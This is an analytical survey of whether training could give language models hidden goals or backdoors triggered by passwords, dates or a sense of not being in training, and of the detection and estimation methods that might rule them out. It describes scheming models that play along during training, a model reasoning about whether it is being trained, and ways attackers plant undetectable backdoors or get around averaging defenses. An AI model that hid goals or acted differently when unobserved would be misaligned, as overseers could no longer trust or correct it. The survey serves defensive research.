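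A strict simplicity prior also implies that if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should often produce models with that goal, even if the training tasks were all about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith finds this implausible and expects a model's goals to have more to do with what it was trained on. There is also less reason to expect simple goals than simple beliefs. Simple beliefs tend to predict well because the world has simple patterns, but there is no "true goal" for a simple goal to match.

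A scheming model needs extra computation to work out that it should play along, and to keep checking whether the time has come to stop. Carlsmith estimates the first step for a network that can take 10,000 steps of computation in sequence. If the reasoning takes ten steps, it uses 0.1 percent of those available, while a simpler goal saves, on a generous estimate, a million weights, or 0.0001 percent of a trillion-weight model. Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra reasoning outweighs the simpler goal, but that other influences on training could easily swamp both effects. The estimate would change if the model could do this reasoning in parallel with its task, or store the conclusion instead of deriving it each time.

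### How cheap is "not in training" as a trigger?

Even if a hidden goal needs an explicit trigger, a trigger that the model already represents, such as a date, may take far fewer bits to specify than a password. Recent models do reason about whether they are in training. Højmark and Newman (2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*) reviewed transcripts of GLM-5.3 in standard behavioral tests for the safety organization Apollo Research. The model occasionally considered that developers might train on its outputs and that its actions could therefore shape later models. The researchers had not tried to elicit this, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models.

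In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, so they are not evidence of a hidden goal. They do suggest that the model had a concept of being in training, which a trigger could use. If that concept is one of about a million that the model can point to, pointing to it takes 20 bits, compared with 150 for the password. Højmark and Newman suspect that the reasoning developed from the model's attempts during reinforcement learning to work out what would earn reward. If so, the model had already learned the concept for another use, and a trigger would only have to add the pointer.

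A simple trigger can be unreliable, though. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning, some of its models reasoned so elaborately about their situation that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model could also correctly recognize a safety test but misjudge which behavior the test rewarded.

Such errors worsen the model's fit to the training data. Suppose a model mistakes training for real use once in a million episodes, misbehaves, and loses 2 bits of fit each time. Over 100 million episodes, it loses 200 bits, as many as the whole password backdoor adds to the description. By contrast, the password almost never sets off the behavior by mistake. A model with a hidden goal could avoid most errors by acting only when it was very confident that it was in real use, but it would then miss many real opportunities.

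### Would training remove a switch that is never used?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes training as a process that strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to rewarded behavior. Three kinds of models can do equally well in training. One wants reward, or continued influence for its own sake. Another is a schemer that wants something else and needs influence to get it. A third has a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the rewarded behavior. Since all three can behave identically in training, some factor other than reward must determine which one training produces.

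Simplicity may favor the first two kinds because a single general motive can replace many special ones. The large number of possible long-term goals favors schemers, while the patchwork has the advantage of needing less reasoning. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect the behavior a model learns in its initial training on text to have a lasting influence, since developers never optimize a model's behavior completely. They give no probabilities for these effects. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, says the main omission is the influence of a model's own reflection on its motives.

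One of their considerations resembles the hopeful argument. If a schemer does nothing in training except seek reward, the part of it that would act otherwise is never used. A model without that part would be simpler, so the schemer might gradually turn into a model whose only goal is reward.

Whether this happens depends on whether training actively removes unused parts. If the trigger never occurs in training, removing the backdoor doesn't lower the training loss, so the loss gradient doesn't push toward removing it. Other pressures, such as a penalty on large weights or competition for capacity, might. Hubinger cited *Sleeper Agents* as evidence that training does not reliably remove deceptive reasoning, since safety training eliminated it in small models but not in large ones. When another commenter objected that the researchers had planted the backdoor, Hubinger conceded that "disprove"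 was too strong and called the result evidence, though not definitive.

### Does gradient descent weight models by simplicity?

All these odds assume that training selects models roughly in proportion to a simplicity prior. Gradient descent doesn't compute description lengths, but it might still select models this way if simpler functions occupy more of the space of possible weights. A function then counts as k bits long if a fraction 2^(−k) of all weight settings computes it, as in Bushnaq's bound.

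*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) found that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and that two variants of gradient descent reached particular functions about as often as random sampling of weights that fit the training data. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the same comparison for a range of network designs and data sets. A function's probability under random sampling was the main factor in how often gradient descent found it, but settings such as the learning rate also had smaller effects.

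Later experiments tested the volume hypothesis, the idea that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data generalize as well as networks trained by gradient descent. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two studies with opposite results. In one, researchers drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and these networks did worse than trained ones. The other used methods from physics to estimate volumes on larger data sets, and typical networks that fitted the data did about as well as carefully trained ones, or better.

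Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each limited to two values, and trained them on 30, 300 or 600 images. They estimated how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that avoids combinations it has already visited often. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the number of images grew.

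*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves for simple settings that random sampling generalizes worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. Large language models are both wide and deep, so these results don't show which effect is larger for them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that even a version of gradient descent designed to sample by volume would need unrealistically long training to do so. Ordinary gradient descent also stops matching sampling by volume at small scales in weight space. A backdoor that needs only a few changed neurons might be a difference at such a scale.

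Other evidence concerns the order in which networks learn. *Position* (2026) reviews findings that image classifiers learn differences between class averages before more complicated statistics, and that language models learn early on which word tends to follow which. Networks also learn smooth functions before rapidly changing ones. Belrose and Pope use this bias toward smooth functions to argue against scheming, which requires a model to change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle cue. But a cue that is subtle in the input can make a large difference in the network's internal activations, as with dates. *Position* adds that networks may learn some patterns first because they are frequent, and that frequent patterns happen to be simple. A frequency bias would work against any trigger that is rare in training, whether its description is short or long.

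The penalty on a backdoor also depends on which kind of simplicity the weights reflect. Sterkenburg notes that experiments on random networks measure simplicity with a standard method for compressing text, as a stand-in for the length of the shortest program. Measuring it by volume in the space of weights could give a very different penalty. Suppose a password detector works only if 1,000 particular weights have the right values, at 2 bits each. Its share of the space of weights is then 2^(−2,000). Summing over 2¹⁵⁰ passwords and a million places to put the detector raises this only to 2^(−1,830), a far stronger penalty than the one based on the shortest program. The penalty could be much smaller if the detector tolerates large errors in its weights or reuses neurons that serve other purposes. Its size in a large language model is unknown.

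The experiments can't settle this, because they don't distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones. Pakman and colleagues scored each network on 10,000 test images and grouped the results in steps of ten images. Two networks that differ only on a trigger found in fewer than one image in 1,000 would usually fall into the same group or neighboring ones. Repeating the training many times wouldn't help much either, since an outcome with probability 2^(−50) would occur about once in 10¹⁵ training runs.

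## Which other guarantees could reach rare behaviors?

A guarantee that rules out a backdoor must use some property that differs between the clean and backdoored models. The two models can have identical training losses and nearly identical description lengths. The sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues uses which features a model depends on, and the imitation learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda uses disagreement between rival models. Other proposals use how the trigger was chosen, the network's internal activity, or known relations between correct answers.

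### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game involving models that answer yes or no. The attacker picks an input distribution and a clean model from a known class. One input is then drawn at random from that distribution to be the trigger. Knowing the trigger, the attacker picks a backdoored model from the same class. This model must give the opposite answer to the clean model on the trigger, and may differ from it on at most a share ε of all inputs, where ε is called the tolerance.

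A coin flip decides whether the defender receives the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger. The defender can read the model's full description and see its outputs on random inputs. The defender then has to say which case it is, and a random guess is right half the time.

The attacker must choose the clean model before learning the trigger, which breaks the symmetry between clean and backdoored models. Take the class of models that output "yes" on exactly one input. If the attacker knew the trigger first, they could choose the clean model that outputs "yes" on the trigger, then backdoor it by switching to a model that outputs "yes" on some other random input. Whether the model was clean or backdoored, the defender would see a random input and a model that outputs "yes" only on an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess.

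Let d again be the VC dimension of the class, which measures how varied its models' answers can be. By the main theorem, the best defender with unlimited computing power wins with probability 1 − (a constant × dε), or one half if that is larger. The defender therefore wins almost always if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The winning method is retraining and voting. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect model's answers, trains a new model on them, and records the new model's answer to the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh random inputs, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect model.

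Each training set is small enough to have about an 80 percent chance of containing no input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. In that case the new model learns only clean answers. The trigger is a random input relative to the clean model, so the new model will probably give the clean answer there too. Voting across the new models corrects for the training sets that do contain a bad label. With the constants in the proof, the defender loses with probability at most about 15dε.

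For the 70B model at 2 bits per weight, d is at most 1.4 × 10¹¹, so keeping the chance of losing below 1 percent requires a tolerance below 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one input in 200 trillion. If the inputs are random ten-token strings, a single password is far rarer than that, at about one in 10⁴⁵. Unlike the Occam bound, which can't exclude rare triggers, this guarantee gets stronger as triggers get rarer.

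This approach is impractical, however, because each retraining would need about 4.2 × 10¹³ labeled inputs, 35 times the number of tokens in the corpus, and the proof's learning algorithm takes exponential time.

ARC argues that it is reasonable to assume a small tolerance for hidden goals, because if ε were large compared with 1/d, the two models would disagree often during training, and training would remove the bad behavior. In the running example, a trigger with a rate of 1/d would appear about nine times in the corpus. But a trigger with a rate of 10⁻¹² has a 30 percent chance of never appearing, and the formula above gives no guarantee at that rate.

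### A role for description length

Christiano and colleagues also give a method that doesn't involve retraining. The defender starts with any prior weighting of the models in the class and multiplies each model's weight by e^(−m × its disagreement rate with the suspect model), where m is a number the defender chooses. The defender then draws one model according to these weights and compares its answer with the suspect's. Replacing the clean model with the backdoored one changes every weight by a factor of at most e^(2mε), so the draw is almost as reliable as if the defender had used the clean model to compute the weights.

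With a simplicity prior and m = 1/(2ε), their lemmas imply

probability that the defender is wrong ≤ (2e ln 2) × ε × L(clean) ≈ 3.8 × ε × L(clean)

So a description length can support a guarantee about one rare input if the trigger is random and the tolerance is known. For the 70B model, the probability is below 1 percent if ε is below 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴. Nobody could carry out the draw, because it requires weighing 2^(140 billion) models.

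### Why this may not work for hidden goals

Christiano and colleagues intended the game as an analogy for hidden goals, and they consider the random trigger the analogy's main flaw. The architecture and the training data determine which inputs activate a hidden goal, so there is no reason to expect a newly trained model to behave correctly on those inputs.

Retraining might reproduce the problem. If ordinary training gave the coding assistant a rule to behave differently after 2030, most of the retrained assistants could learn the same rule, and the majority would then approve the bad behavior. ARC adds that other ways of favoring "normal" models might also favor hidden goals, the same concern as in the debate over simplicity.

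### When efficient detection is impossible

A realistic defender has limited computing time. Christiano and colleagues show that retraining and voting is efficient for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But they prove that no efficient defender can reliably win for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

That proof makes two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that an efficient program can obfuscate circuits so well that nobody can feasibly tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits that behave identically.

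The attacker's clean model is an obfuscated function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. To add the backdoor, the attacker removes the information about one input from the key, writes the opposite answer for that input into the circuit, and obfuscates the result. The two models differ only on that input. Even given the circuit and the input, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing whether the model is backdoored.

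Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a defender who has to judge a model without being given a suspicious input. They prove two main results:

- If one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by querying the model. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones.
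- If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, there is a backdoor for one particular training method, random Fourier features, that no efficient tester can detect even with the model's complete description. This method trains only the last layer of a network whose hidden layer has random weights.

In the second construction, the attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The theorem doesn't extend to language models, whose training adjusts all the layers. None of these results shows that ordinary training would produce such a backdoor by accident.

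### Checking one input instead of the whole model

A run-time check only has to test the input that has just arrived, whereas checking a whole model means finding out whether any possible input is a trigger.

The backdoor in the first of the two theorems shows why this can be easier. Its trigger is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. The model contains the public key. A defender who finds the verification procedure in the model can use it to check each request for a trigger, even though searching for triggers in advance would fail. This check wouldn't work if the attacker had also hidden the procedure.

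Christiano and colleagues prove that a run-time check needing very little computation works for decision trees, which answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. A uniformly random input follows a given path of k questions with probability 2^(−k). If the clean and backdoored trees disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every input that follows the same two paths. Since the trees may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs, the two paths together must contain at least log₂(1/ε) questions. The clean tree's path is probably short because a small tree has few long paths, so the backdoored tree's path is probably long, and the check can detect the trigger by measuring that path's length.

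Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 end points and ε is 2^(−60). The two paths contain at least 60 questions in total. A random input follows a path of 30 or more questions in the clean tree with probability at most 1,000 × 2^(−30), about one in a million. Raising an alarm at 30 questions catches nearly every random trigger, with almost no false alarms and no retraining.

Some defenses examine how a model reaches its answer. Christiano and colleagues call these defenses mechanistic and expect them to work better than retraining against hidden goals, because a defender might recognize the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training. They have few examples, though, and simple versions can fail. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a clean one on a single input, the trigger. At every gate in the formula, each possible combination of incoming signals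 occurs on at least one in eight random inputs, so no gate's activity looks unusual on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes a part that almost never switches on, but nobody knows how to do that for a large network.

### Learning the trigger or correcting the answers

A defender may know something about how the attacker planted the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can learn from those labels which inputs are triggers, a defender can learn it too by running the same training, with no more labeled examples than the attacker used. An attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule too hard to learn, because then the training wouldn't install the backdoor.

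Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, both the attack and the reconstruction succeeded. When recovering the rule would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance. The theorem assumes that the defender has labeled examples of the trigger, which a developer lacks when the password has never appeared.

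Another approach removes backdoors without finding them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a program that adds numbers, wrapping around at some maximum, and gets a random 15 percent of inputs wrong. To compute x + y, the user draws a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, then has it add the two results. The program never receives the original question, so an attacker who corrupted the answer to x + y gains nothing. Each attempt takes three calls, so it fails at most about 45 percent of the time, and a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right.

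They prove similar results for machine-learning tasks in which the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain yes-or-no functions, such as small decision trees. The attacker may choose any trigger, and the defender needs only the model's answers. But the method depends on a known relation between the correct answers to different inputs. A developer has no such relation for programming requests, and so cannot assemble the right program for one request from the programs for random other requests.

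### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

If ruling out a behavior is too hard, a developer might still estimate how likely it is. Jones and colleagues sample many outputs for each test query to estimate the probability that the query produces a harmful one. They let p be the highest such probability among n queries and assume that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten test queries with the highest probabilities.

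Suppose one query in 100 has a harm probability p of at least 0.0045 percent, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.034 percent. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls from 10 to 8, a factor of 0.8. The method applies the same factor to each further tenfold step, so it predicts a p of at least 0.17 percent for one query in 10,000 and 0.6 percent for one in 100,000.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the predicted probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 percent of the time. The figure was 86 percent when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The method was too optimistic in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

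These forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the worst queries are extreme versions of ones already seen. A password violates both assumptions. If no test query contains the password, Srivastava's limit on testers who see only outputs also applies.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) use a model's internals to estimate how often a chosen token would be its top prediction on random inputs from a specified distribution. They tested transformers with one, two or four layers. They used about 4 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, but each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

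One approach, importance sampling, uses gradients to find inputs that make the chosen token more likely, draws them more often, and reduces their weight in proportion. The other approach extrapolates from activations. It splits each activation pattern into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

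Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the behavior, so it fails when the trigger is well hidden. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They therefore see more long-term promise in methods that estimate probabilities from the model's activations. To look for hidden goals, a developer could define an input distribution that gives every possible deployment input some probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic.

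For the password, this would mean detecting a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵ in random ten-token strings. If a clean assistant caused the same harm by accident once in a trillion inputs, that rate would hide the password's much smaller effect, so the definition of catastrophe would have to exclude anything a clean model might do by accident. The extrapolation would also miss a neuron that was inactive in every sample, because the artificial samples only recombine patterns the model has already produced.

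### Follow-up work on rare outputs

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu's method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a billion. The method takes these steps in the space of activations, so it doesn't need to find a triggering text, but it relies on a fitted model of what activations normally look like.

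Which method is best depends on how much worse underestimates are than overestimates. The new method did better in the one- and four-layer models when the two errors counted about equally. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without sampling. Starting from the input distribution, they calculate the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. They prove that, for simple networks of fixed depth with random weights, this method reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, it was sometimes over 100 times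 more efficient than sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to calculating a rare behavior's probability directly from the weights. But the proof only covers the average over networks with random weights. A trained network's weights are not random, and an average over random networks hardly reflects a neuron that someone has set to respond to one password.

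Two more recent methods work on larger models or longer outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts sampling toward partly written texts whose internal representations suggest that the rare event is getting closer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a single fixed prompt. It notes that the ideal guide for such sampling would be the probability that the event will eventually occur, but before the first token, that probability is the number the method is supposed to estimate.

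Searching over outputs for a fixed prompt helps find harmful outputs that a model rarely produces in response to an ordinary request. It doesn't help with a backdoor triggered by a password, because the harmful output is likely once the prompt contains the password, and the hard part is finding that password.

### Guarantees for a neighborhood of each input

A developer could also require that no small change to an input cause harm. This can be built into the Occam bound by replacing the loss on each input with the highest loss on any input within a distance r. The new loss still lies between 0 and 1, so the same proof gives

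expected worst-case loss ≤ worst-case training loss + complexity term

The complexity term is as large as before. Even if the 70B model had no observed failures under this stricter loss, the zero-loss version of the bound would still allow about 8 percent of new inputs to have a harmful neighbor.

A perfect record is also harder to establish, because there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to insert ten tokens at a single point in a request, too many to test. A search for harmful changes can show that the worst-case loss is high, but finding none doesn't show that it is low.

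Averaging avoids this search by changing the model that users receive. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for any distance σ, a developer can average any model's answers over random changes to the input so that inputs much closer together than σ get nearly the same answer, even if an attacker built the model. If the correct answers and the input distribution are smooth enough, the averaged model also stays accurate, although its error grows with σ.

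The guarantee does not cover a trigger that changes the input by more than σ. Attackers who know σ can choose a larger change, or use an error-correcting code so that the trigger survives the random noise. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) describe another way around averaging, in which an attacker who wants a wrong answer on one particular input also corrupts the answers to all its neighbors, with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy.

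The distance is especially difficult to choose for language. Protection against changes of up to five tokens doesn't cover a ten-token password, but protection against ten-token changes would require the assistant to write nearly the same program whether the user asked for a list in ascending or descending order, since those requests differ by one word. A date trigger needs no change to the request if the assistant can tell the year from its context.

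### What each method has to assume

| Method | Assumption about the backdoor or the task | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and voting | Trigger is random and rare compared with 1/d | Model's answers on many inputs, and enormous computing power |
| Path length in decision trees | Trigger is random, and inputs are uniformly random | Model's full structure |
| Relearning a poisoned trigger | Attacker used only the labels of poisoned data | Training procedure and labeled trigger examples |
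| Correcting answers through random questions | Correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern | Model's answers |
| Forecasting from the worst queries | Deployment queries resemble test queries | Output probabilities |
| Estimating from activations | Fitted statistics still hold for very rare inputs | Model's internals and a specified input distribution |
| Averaging over nearby inputs | Trigger makes only a small change, and correct answers vary smoothly | Model's answers |

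The cryptographic results show that access to the weights isn't enough by itself. Knowing how the model was made can help a great deal. In the obfuscated circuit of Christiano and colleagues, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily detect the trigger. In the random-features backdoor, the attacker would have nothing to tamper with if the customer supplied the random numbers and verified the training.

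A developer worried about accidental hidden goals is in a better position than the customer of a dishonest supplier, because the developer can record the training data, the random seeds and every intermediate version of the model. ARC suggests a version of the game in which the defender sees such a record, but it is an open question whether this makes efficient detection possible in general. The *Terminator* experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests that the data alone might not be enough.
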